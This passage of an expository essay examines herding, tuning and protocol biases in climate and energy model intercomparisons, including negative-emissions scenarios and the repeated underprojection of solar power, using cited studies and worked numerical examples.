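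4. If B copies A and the investment fails, the market may conclude that bad luck misled two smart people. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, calls this sharing the blame. If B disagrees and turns out to be wrong, he takes the blame alone.
5. B therefore copies A whatever his signal, and nobody else learns what he knew.

Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Half of all managers are smart, a smart manager's signal is right 80% of the time, and two smart managers always get the same signal. If the market takes B's decision at face value, it gives him these chances of being smart:

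| | A was right | A was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| B agreed with A | 65% | 46% |
| B disagreed with A | 13% | 53% |

When B's signal conflicts with A's, the two columns are equally likely. Disagreeing with A gives B an average reputation of 33%, and agreeing gives him 56%. Once the market realizes that B always copies A, it learns nothing from his decision, so his reputation stays at 50%, which is still better than 33%.

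People who model the year 2100 are in a worse position than B, because nobody will observe the outcome during their careers, so a lone dissenter can't be proved right in that time. Without an observed outcome, the market can judge B only by whether he agreed, and it gives him 60% if he did and 33% if he didn't.

Ottaviani and Sørensen show that this simple version of the argument requires smart managers to make correlated errors only if success and failure were equally likely to begin with. Scharfstein and Stein had thought it always did. If the investment started with a 60% chance of success, the two conflicting signals cancel and leave it at 60%, so B looks best if he invests, even when the signals are independent. If enough managers decide in sequence, one will eventually herd.

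People who care only about being right can also herd. Once enough people have made the same choice, their combined evidence outweighs any one person's private signal, so everyone who follows rationally copies them. Economists call this statistical herding, although each copier is learning from the earlier choices. This harms everyone later in the line, because they can no longer learn anything from the people just ahead of them.

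If a modeling team considers the other teams as good as itself, its best estimate is the average of all the results, including its own. But if every team submits that average, the spread among submissions falls to zero and the organizers' combined estimate stays the same. It is better for teams to submit their own models' results and let the organizers average them.

The investment model fits an intercomparison only loosely, since modelers don't make a single yes-or-no decision in a fixed order. It fits best when teams see each other's first runs and then submit again. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* predicts that people with a high reputation herd less, because they trust their own signals more and can survive a bad outcome. If this carries over to modeling, new teams, which organizers often recruit for their different approach, would be the most likely to herd.

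### Tuning to one temperature record

Climate modelers tune a model by adjusting uncertain parameters until it reproduces chosen observations. *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey in which 22 of 23 modeling centers said they did this. They have little choice, because an error of 1 watt per square meter in the planet's energy balance typically shifts a model's average temperature by 0.5 to 1.5°C, and the cooling effect of clouds alone is uncertain by several watts per square meter. The energy balance was a decisive tuning target for 70% of the centers.

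Tuning to twentieth-century warming is more controversial, because a center that does so can't also use that warming to test its model. In the survey, 35% rated it very important or decisive during development, and 30% said they wouldn't consider it at all.

The warming so far is roughly

$$T \approx \frac{F}{\lambda + \kappa},$$

where $F$ is now the push from all human and natural causes, $\lambda$ is the energy lost to space per degree, as before, and $\kappa$ is the energy the deep ocean takes up per degree. A model can therefore match the record with a small push and a sensitive climate, or with a large push and an insensitive one. In this invented pair, $\kappa$ is 0.7 in both models.

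| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda$ | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Push from greenhouse gases | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Push from aerosols | −1.3 | −0.4 |
| Total push $F$ | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Warming so far | 1.0°C | 1.0°C |
| Eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide (a push of 3.6) | 4.5°C | 2.1°C |

Aerosols are small airborne particles, many of them from burning fuel, and on balance they cool the planet. The size of this cooling is poorly known, so both models' values for it are defensible. The two models' results agree for the past but differ by more than a factor of two for the future.

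Kiehl (2007), in *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity*, found this pattern in real models. Total forcing from human activity differed between them by a factor of two and was smaller in the more sensitive models. Much of the difference came from aerosols, whose assumed effect varied threefold. Crook and Forster (2011), in *A balance between radiative forcing and climate feedback*, examined models from the third phase of CMIP. These generally reproduced the century's warming well, but for different reasons in each model. MIROC3.2(medres), a highly sensitive model, warmed least, while a model of low to middling sensitivity warmed most, because they didn't include the same influences on the climate. Future warming depended much more on each model's feedbacks, so Crook and Forster concluded that researchers couldn't narrow the projections by favoring the models that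 best matched the twentieth century.

The pattern doesn't prove that any center deliberately tuned its model to match the temperature record. Hourdin and colleagues mention other explanations and describe choices that are hard to call tuning. A center might leave a sensitive parameter alone once the match is good, or drop a new treatment of aerosols and clouds because it worsens the match. Thirty centers could do this without looking at each other's results, and their models would still simulate similar past warming.

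At least one center accepted a poor match to observed warming. The CM3 model from the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory in Princeton warmed too little over the century because its aerosols had a strong cooling effect through clouds. Tests after the center had finalized the model showed that a smaller droplet size for the onset of rain would have given more realistic warming, but observations don't support a size that small.

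Later generations of models followed the pattern less closely. Hourdin and colleagues describe the results for CMIP5 as less straightforward. In CMIP6 the models were more sensitive on average, yet they warmed too little in the late twentieth century. *Suppressed Late-20th Century Warming in CMIP6 Models Explained by Forcing and Feedbacks* (Smith and Forster, 2021) attributes part of this to the higher sensitivity, which amplified the cooling from aerosols. Aerosol cooling still counteracted the warming from high sensitivity, but it was too strong for the models to match the record. The ensemble probably would not have missed past warming in this way if every center had tuned closely to it. The spread of climate sensitivity also grew in CMIP6, whereas herding on sensitivity would have narrowed it.

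CMIP7 will be harder to interpret than CMIP6. Assessors gave less weight to the CMIP6 models that warmed too fast, so every center now knows that an outlier can be discounted. A center that submits a less sensitive model this time may have improved how the model represents clouds in response to the evidence, or it may just want to avoid being discounted. The sensitivity figure alone won't be enough to tell which.

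Modelers learn something by fitting the temperature record, since a model that contradicts it badly is probably wrong. But natural variability can change a century's warming by about 0.1°C either way, so a center that insists on a closer match is fitting noise. The record also constrains the ratio in the formula much better than it constrains $\lambda$, so the models' agreement about past warming is weak evidence about sensitivity, however many models there are. Hourdin and colleagues warn that if the centers settle on one set of targets, the spread of their results will shrink, which will hide the uncertainty without reducing it. The same caution applies to the similar monetary models that economists fitted to overlapping US data.

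### Social influence among energy modelers

There is less direct evidence of social influence. Some Energy Modeling Forum participants revised their demand elasticities after discussion, which may have been herding. It was learning if somebody had shown them how consumers responded to an earlier price rise, but closer to herding if they only found out that most people in the room used a higher number. Even then, the majority's number is weak evidence about the true elasticity if the others had studied the question separately. Huntington does not report the old and new values or the reasons for the revisions, so the case could be learning or herding.

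The US government economists who found their cost estimate near the average of ten models had no reason to change it, so this wasn't herding. They learned that their model was typical, but not that its estimate was right. It would be more useful to know what they would have done with an estimate half the average, and whether they would have checked as carefully for mistakes in a model whose estimate was near the average.

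The integrated assessment models that Gillingham and colleagues compared are a more suspicious case. Their baselines agreed closely but their responses to changed parameters did not, so the close baselines didn't come from agreement about how the climate and the economy work.

Huntington also expects problems if teams test their models against history together, because they would compete to match the known record, and a complicated model can be arbitrarily adjusted in many ways to do so. He would rather each team run such tests alone. He describes an alternative by the economist Richard Tol, who did not have access to ten teams' models. Tol instead fitted a statistical formula to each model's published results for future carbon taxes, then applied the formulas to past European climate policy. This gave the teams no chance to adjust their models, but a simple formula may misrepresent the model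 it stands for.

### Tests for herding

The most direct test needs two sets of results, one that the teams submit before they see each other's and one from after the discussion. For each team, the organizers can calculate the share of the gap it closed,

$$g_i = \frac{y_i^{\text{sealed}} - y_i^{\text{revised}}}{y_i^{\text{sealed}} - m},$$

where $m$ is the average of the other teams' sealed results. A team that moves from 60 to 45 when the others average 40 has closed 75% of the gap.

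A large $g$ isn't proof of herding, because outliers are more likely than other teams to have made a mistake, and correcting it will usually bring them closer to the rest. The organizers therefore need to know how much of the move the evidence justifies. If the team says it corrected a fuel price, it can rerun the sealed version of its model with only that correction. If the result is 54, the new price explains 6 of the 15 points, and the team has to account for the other 9.

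Teams can herd even when every correction they make fixes a real error. For example, a team's model might give 100 because of a programming error, when it would otherwise give 140. If the other teams' results are also near 100, nobody will look for the error. When teams check only surprising results, they fix the errors that move them away from the average but keep those that move them toward it.

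When outcomes are available, organizers can compare the spread between models with the error of their average. If reality behaves like one more draw from the distribution the models came from, the average of $N$ models should have a mean squared error of about $(1 + 1/N)s^2$, where $s$ is the standard deviation between the models. With five teams and $s = 10$, the typical error should be about 11. Suppose the sealed results match this over many forecasts, and discussion then reduces $s$ to 5 but the error only to 10. The teams learned a little, but the smaller spread implies an error of 5.5. Shared code or data could also make the error larger than the spread implies, but they would affect both rounds, so the change between rounds is what matters. In the wheat exercise with a common calibration procedure, the error fell along with the spread, so at least part of that convergence was an improvement.

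Financial economists have a test for herding that needs only one round of forecasts. If a forecast is an analyst's honest median, the outcome should be above it half the time, whatever the other analysts have said. Suppose the consensus for a company's earnings is 100 and an analyst honestly expects 110. An analyst who herds might publish 104, and the outcome will be above that forecast more than half the time. One who exaggerates might publish 118, and the outcome will usually be lower. *Who Herds?* (Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati, 2006) applied this test to stock analysts and found that they exaggerate. Their forecasts tended to be too far from the consensus, in the direction their own information favored.

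That result is a good reason not to assume that modeling teams herd. Modelers may also gain from standing out, since a surprising projection is easier to publish than one near the average. If so, the spread of projections overstates how much modelers disagree. But analysts see a company's earnings within months, and one who alone was right can become famous. Long-range modelers don't have that prospect, so the finding applies better to weekly flu forecasts than to climate projections for 2100.

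### Safeguards and what they cost

A sealed first round takes little extra work where teams already submit trial runs, because the organizers only have to store a copy before the meeting at which everyone compares results. Its main drawback is that first submissions contain many plain mistakes, such as wrong units and misread instructions, which teams won't want on public record. Releasing the sealed results with the final ones and the corrections would make these mistakes less embarrassing. Sealing also can't undo convergence from before the exercise began. Detecting it requires comparing each team's baselines across successive studies.

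At Chicken Creek, the workshop and the site visit both came before the second prediction, so nobody can tell how much the modelers learned from seeing the site and how much they learned from each other. An extra round of predictions between the visit and the workshop would have made it possible to separate the two.

Each logged revision needs a reason precise enough for someone to rerun the model with and without the change. "Improved calibration" is too vague. Keeping a log takes time, and a team that revised its model only to get closer to the average can usually find a respectable reason afterward. Climate modelers have been reluctant even to describe their tuning, and CMIP5 didn't require them to. Hourdin and colleagues think some modelers saw tuning as tinkering that didn't belong in the scientific literature, or feared that openness would help people who dispute climate projections.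 They recommended that CMIP6 centers document their tuning targets, say whether they had used the twentieth-century trend, and note any parameter they had to push to its limit. Schmidt, Bader and colleagues (2017), in *Practice and philosophy of climate model tuning across six US modeling centers*, likewise see growing recognition that both users and other developers need this information.

Hourdin and colleagues also suggest that a center publish two or more versions of its model that differ only in their tuning. A center could build one version with high sensitivity and one with low, both matching the observed warming, and test them on the last ice age, where getting the right answer may depend on different parameters. This would show how little the warming record constrains sensitivity. But it would also multiply the computing time needed by centers that already struggle to finish their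 required runs.

Organizers can promise to publish every valid result and not to rank teams by their distance from the average, so that outliers aren't penalized. The drawback is that some outliers are bad models, and they will widen the range of results until someone has outside evidence against them. Organizers who ask an outlying team to explain its result should put the same questions to a few randomly chosen teams near the average. Those teams will resent the extra work, and the check will usually find nothing, but it is the only one of these safeguards that would catch the error in the model that gave 100.

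## Negative emissions in integrated assessment models

In most integrated assessment model (IAM) scenarios that keep warming below 2°C, people late this century remove more carbon dioxide from the air than they emit. The modeling teams could agree on this without following one another, because most of them solved the same kind of cost problem for the same kind of target, and the cheapest solution was usually to emit now and remove carbon dioxide later.

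The scenarios relied most on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) to remove carbon dioxide. Plants absorb carbon dioxide as they grow, a power station burns them, and its operator captures and buries the gas. Many scenarios also include new forests, and some include machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air. Net emissions are negative only when removals exceed the world's remaining emissions, so a scenario can include large removals and still have positive net emissions.

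### How a model finds the cheapest path

In *The welfare properties of climate targets*, Coppens and Venmans (2023) distinguish two main approaches. In cost-benefit analysis, the modeler weighs the damage from warming against the cost of cutting emissions, as in the estimates of the social cost of carbon that Gillingham and colleagues compared. In cost-effectiveness analysis, the modeler takes a target as given and looks for the cheapest way to meet it. Most scenarios with strict climate targets use the second approach.

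The team gives the model a list of technologies with their costs and limits on how fast each can grow. A solver then searches for the investments with the lowest total discounted cost. Reduced to its core, the problem is

$$\min_{a_t} \sum_t \frac{C_t(a_t)}{(1+r)^t} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_t (B_t - a_t) \le Q,$$

where $B_t$ is emissions without climate policy, $a_t$ the cut in year $t$, $C_t$ its cost, $r$ the discount rate, and $Q$ the carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide the world may emit over the century. If the technologies include removal, $a_t$ can be larger than $B_t$.

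On the cheapest path, cutting one more tonne of emissions has the same discounted cost in every year, because otherwise shifting a tonne of cuts from one year to another would lower the total cost. *The role of the discount rate for emission pathways and negative emissions* (Emmerling, Drouet and colleagues, 2019) reports that detailed IAMs use discount rates of around 5 to 6% a year. At 5%, the $300 cost of removing a tonne in sixty years has a present value of only $16, so the model avoids emitting that tonne now only if doing so costs no more than $16. At 2%, the limit is $91.

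A hypothetical world with two dates shows how the discount rate and the target interact. Without a policy, it would emit 100 units in 2025 and 100 in 2075. Its budget is 60 units, so it has to cut 140 in total. Cutting $a$ units at either date costs $a^2/2$, and cutting more than 100 at one date means net removal at that date.

| Discount rate and rule | Emissions in 2025 | Emissions in 2075 | Highest running total |
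|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, total must be 60 by the end | 89 | −29 | 89 |
| 2%, total must be 60 by the end | 62 | −2 | 62 |
| 5%, total may never exceed 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 5%, no net removal available | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Large net removals appear only when the discount rate is high, the target applies at the end of the period, and a removal technology is available. Discounted to 2025, the path with 29 units of net removal costs 786, while the path that never exceeds the budget costs 1,236. Without discounting, the first path costs about 8,350 and the second about 5,800. Discounting makes the first path less expensive because people in 2075 pay nearly all of its cost.

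Cost-effectiveness analysis also usually leaves out climate damage. The model therefore adds no cost for higher temperatures in the middle of the century, as long as cumulative emissions are within the limit by 2100.

### How common removals became

Fuss, Canadell and colleagues (2014), in *Betting on negative emissions*, counted the scenarios behind the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report. Of the 116 that kept greenhouse gas concentrations in the lowest range, consistent with staying below 2°C, 101 had net negative emissions in the second half of the century. In some scenarios, bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) removed 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide or more by 2100. The remaining budget for a 66% chance of staying below 2°C was no more than 1,200 billion tonnes, so these removals nearly doubled what the world could emit. By 2050, BECCS was already removing 2 to 10 billion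 tonnes a year in the scenarios below 2°C, while the oceans absorb about 9 billion.

Fuss and colleagues cite a comparison of ten Earth system models, climate models that include the carbon cycle, in which two-thirds also required net negative emissions. Those models calculated which emissions would fit a prescribed path of carbon dioxide in the air, and that path had come from an IAM, so the comparison isn't independent evidence that the world needs net negative emissions.

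For the Sixth Assessment Report, the IPCC (2022) gave a range of 30 to 780 billion tonnes of CO2 removed by BECCS by 2100 in pathways that limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot (temporarily exceeding the target). It couldn't give a total for all removal methods, partly because teams reported them differently. Two model families, MESSAGE from Austria and REMIND from Germany, supplied a large share of the strictest pathways. Pathway databases count variants of one model separately, so a count such as "101 of 116" doesn't mean that 101 independent studies agreed.

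*The trouble with negative emissions* (Anderson and Peters, 2016) attacked the reliance on carbon dioxide removal. It said that policymakers hardly discussed removals, even though very few scenarios had explored how to stay below 2°C without them. Magill (2016) quotes Anderson and Peters' description of the technologies as "an unjust and high-stakes gamble" and reports their concern that the promise of removal could delay cuts in emissions. If the technology then failed, the extra carbon dioxide emitted during the delay would remain in the atmosphere.

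In *The promise of negative emissions*, Lackner (2016) replied that Anderson and Peters had no evidence that faith in removals had caused any delay. This is a fair objection, but it concerns a claim about politics that comparing models couldn't settle. It also doesn't answer the complaint that the scenarios depended on a technology nobody had used at close to the required scale. An earlier count by Anderson, reported in Skeptical Science's *The Road to Two Degrees, Part One*, shows how few alternatives policymakers had. Of 400 scenarios with at least an even chance of staying below 2°C, 344 assumed large-scale removals. The other 56 assumed that global emissions would peak in 2010, but actual emissions did not peak that year.

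### The runs that nobody could report

The scenarios in a database are also a biased sample of what the models can do. If a model can't meet a strict target, its team has no cost to report, and the average then covers only the models that found the target easiest. Here are invented costs from four models, as percentages of economic output:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Average of reported results |
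|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose target | 1.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Strict target | 2.0 | 3.0 | no solution | no solution | 2.5 |

The strict target doubles the cost in both models that can meet it, but the average cost falls from 3.0 to 2.5 because C and D drop out. If costs had doubled in C and D as well, the average would have been 6.0. The range also shrinks from 4.5 percentage points to 1, which looks like growing agreement.

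Tavoni and Tol (2009), in *Counting Only the Hits?*, found this pattern in the Energy Modeling Forum's 22nd study, EMF 22. Nine models reported costs, two of them in two versions, so the 11 versions could have produced 110 results across the study's ten scenarios. The teams reported only 68. For the strictest target, with all countries cutting emissions at once, seven versions found a solution if they could temporarily exceed the target (overshoot), and only two if they couldn't. Yet the average reported cost was slightly lower without overshoot, at 2.58% of output compared with 2.70%.

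The two economists estimated the missing costs with a regression fitted to the reported ones. It related the logarithm of cost to the strictness of the target, whether overshoot was possible, whether developing countries joined late, and which model produced the result. Including the estimates raised the average cost without overshoot from 2.58% to 8.03%.

The 8% figure is much less certain than the direction of the bias. The regression assumes that a stricter target multiplies costs by the same factor in every model, and it extrapolates to targets that most of the models couldn't meet. A model that finds no solution for a target also has no true cost for the 8% figure to estimate. Organizers should report the number of failures next to the average, and compare costs between two targets only for models that solved both.

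Model intercomparison projects should report why each run failed. The overview of the EMF 22 study, quoted in Climate CoLab's *Detail on EMF 22 response surface boundaries*, lists several reasons. The solver could break down at high carbon prices, or limits on how quickly an energy industry can grow could rule out a solution. Under the study's protocol, the organizers also asked teams not to submit scenarios whose carbon price started above $1,000 a tonne in 2012, which directly excluded expensive results.

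Counting only completed model runs also makes removals look more necessary than they may be. In EMF 22, every model that met the target without overshoot included BECCS. Tavoni and Tol expected more teams to add BECCS so they could run strict scenarios, which would narrow the range of cost estimates even if nobody had learned anything new about the technology.

### Changing the target, the discount rate or demand

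Scenario modelers can reply that they did what the protocol required, which was to find the cheapest way to reach a target in 2100. *Harmonization vs. fragmentation* (Blanford, Kriegler and Tavoni, 2014) describes a later Forum study in which the stricter of two concentration targets applied only in 2100, while the looser one could never be exceeded. Comparing the two targets therefore also meant comparing two rules about overshoot.

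Rogelj, Huppmann and colleagues (2019), in *A new scenario logic for the Paris Agreement long-term temperature goal*, put much of the blame on this design. They argue that end-of-century targets imply, contradictorily, that the best way to stay below a limit is to exceed it first. They propose setting three things separately: the year in which carbon dioxide emissions reach net zero, the total emitted until then, and the amount of net removal afterward. The first two largely determine when warming peaks and how high it gets, provided other greenhouse gases are also controlled. The third determines whether temperatures then stay level or fall.

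In one IAM, modelers kept the basic rules but stopped the solver from offsetting extra emissions before peak warming with removals after it. Scenarios with similar peak warming could then have anything from zero to more than 10 billion tonnes of net removal a year. The restriction also made the results depend much less on the discount rate. Johansson, Azar and colleagues (2020), in *The role of negative carbon emissions in reaching the Paris climate targets*, likewise found in two IAMs that net negative emissions depend largely on how the modeler represents the target.

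Emmerling and colleagues kept the end-of-century budget and changed the discount rate instead. They used WITCH, an IAM that had supplied many scenarios to the IPCC, and ran it with eight discount rates, seven carbon budgets and three sets of removal technologies. These are the results for a budget of 1,000 billion tonnes with both BECCS and direct air capture available:

| | 5% discount rate | 2% discount rate |
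|---|---|---|
| Carbon price in 2020, per tonne | $21 | $55 |
| Carbon price in 2100, per tonne | $1,093 | $289 |
| Year of net zero emissions | 2072 | 2079 |
| Net removals, as a share of the budget | 46% | 16% |

The lower discount rate cut net removals by about 300 billion tonnes. The world reached net zero later because larger early cuts had left fewer emissions to undo. At 5%, the costs of climate policy, as a share of output, were four times as high for people living between 2080 and 2110 as for those living between 2020 and 2050. At 2 to 3%, they were about equal for the two groups.

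Emmerling and colleagues prefer the lower discount rates, partly because most economists who study long-term public decisions recommend similar ones. A rate of 5 or 6% resembles the market return investors expect, so it may better predict which power plants companies will build. An IAM normally uses one rate both to predict investment and to weigh the interests of different generations, though no single rate suits both purposes.

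Energy demand is another assumption that teams can change. Grubler and colleagues (2018) built a scenario in which the world's final energy use falls by about 40% by 2050 while living standards rise. Warming stays within 1.5°C without BECCS or direct air capture, and land provides the remaining removals. This shows that the large engineered removals were avoidable, but it replaces an optimistic assumption about removal with a demanding one about efficiency and behavior. Models that overestimate the cost of solar power, as many did, also make burying carbon later look better by comparison.

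### How much came from the protocol

The end-of-century target explains much of why net negative emissions appeared in nearly every strict scenario. When Rogelj and colleagues capped peak warming instead, the same kind of model no longer produced net negative emissions automatically, and the modeler had to decide whether to include them. But the evidence comes from only a few models, so it doesn't show how much the removals in the whole IPCC database would have shrunk with a peak-warming cap.

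The amount of carbon removal in a model's results depends heavily on which technologies it includes. Across all the WITCH runs, making BECCS available raised net removals by about 15% of the carbon budget compared with having neither BECCS nor direct air capture, and making both available raised them by about 54% of the budget. Lowering the discount rate by three percentage points reduced net removals by about 20% of the budget on average. WITCH assumes that direct air capture starts at $185 a tonne for equipment and $90 for operation, plus energy, and that the world can add enough capacity each year to capture another billion tonnes annually. No industry of that size exists, so the team has little to check these numbers against.

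Other IAMs also differ from WITCH under similar conditions. In a database of scenarios from five models with budgets near 1,000 billion tonnes, net removals averaged 14% of the budget, compared with 46% in WITCH at a 5% rate. The technologies weren't identical, so the gap doesn't isolate structural uncertainty, but it does show that an end-of-century target alone doesn't determine the amount of net removals.

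Both explanations partly apply to the discount rate. Protocols generally let teams choose the rate, and most chose similar values, so comparing their results couldn't show how strongly the rate affected those results. Emmerling and colleagues recommend testing discount rates across several models, as earlier studies did with technology and economic growth.

Some removals would remain under any protocol. Fuss and colleagues point out that farming, industry and transport will probably still emit greenhouse gases that are very hard to eliminate and must be offset. A cap on peak warming can make net negative emissions unnecessary later in the century, but the world may still need removals to reach net zero.

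### Land, storage and the CMIP7 scenarios

Limits on land and storage can rule out some of the cheapest paths. According to Fuss and colleagues, BECCS on the scale of the earlier scenarios could need 100 to more than 300 exajoules of bioenergy a year by 2050. Rogelj and colleagues say that concerns about food, water and land grow above roughly 150 exajoules a year. In *Sustainability limits needed for CO2 removal*, Deprez and colleagues (2024) propose first estimating how much removal the land can support without serious harm to people and nature, then looking for pathways within that limit.

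In *A prudent planetary limit for geologic carbon storage*, Gidden and colleagues (2025) estimated that the world can safely store about 1,460 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide underground, after excluding places where burying it would be risky. Carbon captured from fossil fuels has to share this space with removals. Even if removals used all of it, they would lower global temperature by only about 0.7°C. If a model treats storage as cheap and practically unlimited, its solution won't account for the need to save space for later generations.

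According to *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, the low scenarios reflect some limits on how quickly the world can cut emissions and expand removals. Two of the seven scenarios aim for 1.5°C of warming at the end of the century. In the Very Low scenario, warming exceeds 1.5°C by as little as the designers consider plausible. In the Low-to-Negative scenario, cuts begin later, warming peaks higher, and by 2100 the world removes more greenhouse gas than it emits. Climate modelers can compare the two to study how a larger overshoot affects ice, sea level and ecosystems, even if temperature later falls back to the same level.

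The pair makes overshoot an explicit choice instead of a by-product of the solver. But the designers chose one IAM run, called a marker, to represent each scenario. Climate models that use the marker all receive the same emissions, so their results can't show how much the IAM teams disagree about removals. The designers asked the teams for alternative versions and are keeping them in a separate database. They also acknowledge that the discount rate affects when emissions fall, but consider comparing such modeling assumptions outside the project's scope.

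For 1.5°C, the choice of target design matters less than it did in 2014. IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7* notes that, on preliminary estimates, even the lowest new scenario no longer stays below 1.5°C. If a protocol forbade exceeding that level, no model would now find a solution. Bringing temperature back down within the century will probably require net removal, though modelers can still limit the amount by keeping the peak low.

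## Why energy models kept underprojecting solar power

The IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report emphasized bioenergy and carbon capture but did not identify solar power as strategically important. Creutzig, Agoston and colleagues (2017), in *The underestimated potential of solar energy to mitigate climate change*, found this surprising because solar was growing fast and has a small environmental footprint. They concluded that models had consistently projected too little solar power. According to Fraunhofer ISE's *New Study*, they expected solar to supply 30 to 50% of the world's electricity in 2050, compared with 5 to 17% in earlier projections.

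### Projections and outcomes

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, publishes the *World Energy Outlook* every year. Its best-known scenario, called New Policies up to the 2018 edition and Stated Policies since, includes measures that governments have adopted or announced. The agency's *Renewables* reports contain actual forecasts for about the next five years. The table gives solar capacity in gigawatts (GW).

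| IEA publication | Scenario | Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection from 2000 | Not named | 18 GW in total by 2020 | 135 GW added in 2020 alone |
| *World Energy Outlook 2018* | New Policies | Yearly additions fall to 90 GW by 2035 | 553 GW added in 2024 |
| *World Energy Outlook 2023* | Stated Policies | 500 GW added in 2030 | 553 GW added in 2024 |
| *Renewables 2025* | Main forecast | Nearly 600 GW added in 2025 | 605 GW |

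The oldest figure comes from Energy Bulletin, which doesn't identify the scenario, so it may not have been the agency's central one. In the 2018 scenario, described in pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018), the solar market shrank for well over a decade. PV Tech's *IEA* gives the 2023 figure for 2030, a level the world reached and passed six years early. The last row is a weak test because the agency published that forecast in October 2025.

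Auke Hoekstra, a Dutch researcher, has for years plotted the Outlook's projections against actual installations. Koomey describes the pattern in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*. Each New Policies projection started from the latest yearly additions and held them roughly constant. The next edition raised the starting point but again kept additions roughly flat.

Older projections expected solar power to grow, but too slowly. Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated* reports that the IEA projected growth of 16 to 32% a year between 1998 and 2010, while actual growth ranged from 20 to 72% and averaged 38%. Greenpeace, which had no reason to play solar down, also projected too little. Yet an analysis of every IEA Outlook from 1993 to 2022, reported by pv magazine, found the projections of total energy demand largely accurate, so the agency's error was in missing a change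 in what supplied that demand.

IAMs also underestimated how fast solar costs would fall. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, examined 2,905 projections of the yearly fall in the cost of building solar plants between 2010 and 2020. Nine IAM teams had reported them in a comparison called AMPERE. The average projection was 2.6% a year and all were below 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year. A plant that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020 at the average projected rate, $54 at 6%, and $20 at the actual rate.

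### Which scenarios have more solar

The AMPERE teams agreed that costs would fall slowly, but solar scenarios vary widely overall. Eker's *Drivers of photovoltaic uncertainty* describes a study in which Jaxa-Rozen and Trutnevyte (2021) collected 1,550 scenarios, including 1,360 used by the IPCC. Solar supplied between almost nothing and 300 exajoules a year in 2050. They labeled each scenario by the organization that produced it, the type of model, what the model covered and the policies it assumed, then used machine learning to find which labels best predicted the growth of solar.

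pv magazine's *Guessing game with 1550 PV outcome scenarios* (2021) reports that general properties of the models and publications predicted the correct fifth of the range for 73% of the scenarios, compared with 20% for random guessing. Policy assumptions were the most informative overall. Among the 190 scenarios from outside the IPCC set, the type of organization and the model's boundaries mattered most. Those scenarios averaged 4.5 times as much solar capacity as the IPCC's in 2030 and 3.7 times as much in 2050.

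Only 116 of the scenarios came with cost data, so these results don't show that the organization matters more than the cost assumptions. Different cost assumptions can more than double the amount of solar power in a single model. An organization may also choose cost assumptions that suit its view of solar, in which case part of the organization's apparent effect would be due to those assumptions.

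### Costs that fell too slowly in the models

Old data alone can cause a large error. When a cost falls by 15% a year, a three-year-old figure is 63% too high. The IAM projections that Way and colleagues examined started from 2010, even when the teams produced them years later. ISFH's *Systematic Underestimation* reviews 60 scenarios and finds that studies using outdated data still often give solar too small a role.

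The interest rates assumed in models can also go out of date. Solar plants need no fuel, so their owners pay most of the cost at the start, usually with borrowed money. If they repay the construction cost over 25 years, the yearly payment is about a third higher at 7% interest than at 4%.

Modelers often represent falling costs with Wright's law. Each time the total capacity ever built doubles, the cost falls by a fixed percentage, the learning rate $L$. If capacity grows from $X_0$ to $X$, the cost goes from $C_0$ to

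$$C = C_0(1-L)^n, \qquad n = \log_2\frac{X}{X_0},$$

where $n$ is the number of doublings. These are the costs for three illustrative learning rates, starting from $100:

| Doublings | $L$ = 15% | $L$ = 20% | $L$ = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $61 | $51 | $42 |
| 5 | $44 | $33 | $24 |
| 7 | $32 | $21 | $13 |

A model with a 15% learning rate instead of 20% makes solar 20% too expensive after three doublings of capacity and 53% too expensive after seven. Seven doublings is realistic, because capacity has to double slightly more than seven times to grow from the 18 GW in the projection from 2000 to the total of about 2,800 GW that PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* gives for the end of 2025.

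The error grows if capacity also doubles too few times in the model. Suppose capacity grows by 24% a year in the model, the middle of the IEA's old range, and by 38% in reality. After ten years, it has doubled 3.1 times in the model and 4.6 times in reality. If the learning rate is 15% in the model and 20% in reality, a starting cost of $100 falls to $60 in the model and $35 in reality. Many IAMs also use the cost to calculate how much solar gets built, so a cost that is too high reduces construction, which in turn keeps the cost high. Way and colleagues warn that small errors can quickly grow in this loop.

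Many teams also set a floor cost, below which the modeled cost can't fall. With a 20% learning rate and a floor of $50, the cost in the example stops falling soon after the third doubling. Without the floor, it would reach $21 by the seventh. Actual solar costs have repeatedly fallen below the floors in IAMs. Way and colleagues know of no empirical evidence for floor costs and leave them out of their own forecasts.

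### Limits on how much gets built

Teams capped the growth of solar capacity to keep their models realistic. In a model that combines Wright's law with perfect foresight, the cheapest solution can be to build an enormous amount of solar almost at once, because early plants make all later ones cheaper. No real industry could expand that fast, but nobody knows the right limit. Yearly additions grew by about 35% a year between 2020 and 2025. A 20% cap on that growth would have allowed only 336 GW in 2025, little more than half of what the world installed.

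Other limits represent the difficulty of using solar power, which is plentiful at noon and absent at night. A model that doesn't simulate individual hours can't directly show what this costs, so the team may add a charge that rises with solar's share of electricity, require backup plants, or cap the share. Jaxa-Rozen and Trutnevyte noted that choices about how to model the power system can change the projected amount of solar by a factor of two. Battery costs have fallen by roughly 10% a year, so a charge that was reasonable when it was set can soon be too high. These limits are easier to justify than a floor cost, though, because storage and stronger grids do cost money.

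The last mechanism is the assumption that current policy won't change. If a subsidy is due to expire in three years, a stated-policies scenario generally lets it expire, and projected construction slows from then on. In practice, governments often renew or replace such subsidies.

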